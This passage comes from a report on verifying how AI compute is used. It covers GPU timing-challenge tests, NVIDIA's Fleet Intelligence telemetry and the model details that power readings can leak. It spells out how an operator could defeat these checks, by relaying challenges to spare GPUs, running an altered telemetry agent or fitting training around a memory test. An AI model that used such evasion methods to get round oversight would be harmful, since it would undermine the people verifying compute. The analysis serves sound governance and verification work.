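Even perfect agreement would not show that the declared work ran. The verifier would have to establish that by another method, such as rerunning the work.

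### Tests that do not use the counters

Monfared and colleagues take a different approach, for cases in which neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. The verifier sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If other work is using the same part of the GPU, the answer comes late. They built four such tests:

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
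| Hash search | Try random inputs until one gives a hash below a set value | Other use of cores and memory |
| Sequential delay | Repeat a calculation in which each step needs the last result | Other use of the ordinary cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Other use of the tensor cores |
| Memory residency | Hash random parts of a large data block held in the GPU's memory | Moving the block elsewhere to make room |

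The hash and sequential tests ran on a T4, an older and smaller data center GPU, and the matrix and memory tests ran on an H100. Language models running at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more.

The time for a hash search depends on luck, so even on an idle GPU its standard deviation is as large as its average, and a single late answer is weak evidence of a slowdown. The error in an average of n searches falls with the square root of n, so a verifier would need about 100 searches to recognize a 20% slowdown at two standard deviations. The time for the sequential test varies much less.

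The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with incompressible random data, then asked for hashes that required reading it in an unpredictable order. When the data was in the host's memory instead, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer. They could still tell the two cases apart over a network. A 72-billion-weight language model pushed part of the data out of the GPU's memory and produced the same kind of delay.

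All the tests have drawbacks. The first three raised power consumption because they keep the GPU working on puzzles. The hash and sequential tests also noticeably slowed a language model running alongside. The memory test used almost no extra power because it ran only at random moments, up to two minutes apart, but it occupies most of the GPU's memory. A company could hardly accept that on GPUs that serve customers, so the test is more practical for GPUs that the operator has declared idle.

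Even there, it might not prevent a large training run. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the test leaves about 20 free. Training with Adam takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 6.4 terabytes for a 400-billion-weight model. Divided among 16,000 GPUs, that is 0.4 gigabytes each. The GPUs also need memory for intermediate results, but the run might still fit, though it would probably be slower.

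Monfared and colleagues do not report false-positive or false-negative rates, and they describe the tests as indicators rather than cryptographic proof. The competing workloads they describe are language models running inference, so the experiments do not show that the tests can distinguish training from inference. They also acknowledge that an operator could pass the challenge to another GPU of the same model. A developer with 20,000 H100s could therefore set aside a few to answer challenges for the rest, though passing challenges on may be harmless in other settings. Kimpson and colleagues raise the related objection that the tests run on the operator's own hardware. The tests could usefully supplement power readings from an independent meter, particularly for spot checks on idle machines.

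### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects GPU telemetry from many companies' data centers. It is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants, and NVIDIA describes it as opt-in and installed by the customer. A small program on each host sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where customers can see which GPUs are overheating, failing or idle.

*Data Collection Rationale* lists many more readings than most management controllers publish. They include power, total energy, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, utilization, and traffic over PCIe and NVLink. They also include the share of time the tensor cores are active, with separate figures for integer, half-precision and double-precision work. If the operator is honest, these readings provide most of what compute accounting requires.

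All of this telemetry is in-band, and NVIDIA calls the program that collects it an in-band agent. Whoever controls the host can stop the program or run an altered copy. Altering it is easy because NVIDIA published the source code so that customers can check what the program collects.

The service also includes attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but not on Hopper. Once a day or on request, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. As described, the signature does not cover the power and utilization readings, so a GPU could pass the check while an altered program on the host sent false telemetry about it.

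If a tenant agreed to run the program, a cloud company could compare the power the program reports for a GPU with the controller's reading for the same GPU. A match would not prove that the tensor-core figures were true, but a tenant who falsified them would have to keep them plausible given a power reading the tenant could not change.

### What the readings disclose about a customer

Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine counters as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or program code. Leaving these out does make the counters far less intrusive than a review of the code. But an observer can still learn from power and utilization how many GPUs a company uses, when a large run starts, how often it fails and how customer traffic grows. A competitor could use the start and end of a run to guess when a new model will be released. Fleet Intelligence also records serial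 numbers, host names and IP addresses, which connect the readings to particular machines.

The rhythm of training steps can reveal something about the model. For the run on 16,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, each step takes about six seconds, which is slow enough to see in one-second readings. An observer who knows those three figures can calculate

weights × tokens per step = step time × GPUs × operations per second per GPU / 6 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁸

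If the observer guesses a batch size of 16 million tokens per step, the estimated model size is 400 billion weights. A wrong batch size would make the estimate wrong, and for a mixture-of-experts model the estimate would include only the weights used for each token. Still, many companies keep even a rough figure for model size secret.

Faster sampling reveals more because it separates the parts of a step. In this example the forward pass takes about two seconds. If the model has 100 layers and the GPUs work through them in order, each layer takes about 20 milliseconds. A controller that reads power once a second cannot distinguish the layers, but a probe that takes 200,000 readings a second would get about 4,000 from each. Maia and colleagues (2022) showed that such details can be recovered. They worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable,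 according to Rahman and Tajdari's summary.

A verifier therefore has a reason to collect only the data it needs. Daily energy totals are enough for compute accounting, and one-second readings may be enough to recognize undisguised training. O'Gara and colleagues recommend monitoring only large systems of high-end AI chips, sharing only narrowly specified data and, where possible, checking compliance on the chip itself so that little data has to leave it. They cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for US agencies to listen in. Objections over privacy and security weaknesses kept it from wide use, and a monitoring system that seemed similar could fail for the same reason.

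As a compromise, the operator could keep the detailed readings in the data center and send the verifier only the energy totals and a hash of the full record each day. If the totals looked wrong, inspectors could ask to see that day's record on site and use the hash to check that nobody had changed it since. The hash would not prove that the record was accurate when the operator made it, so the GPUs would still have to sign their readings.
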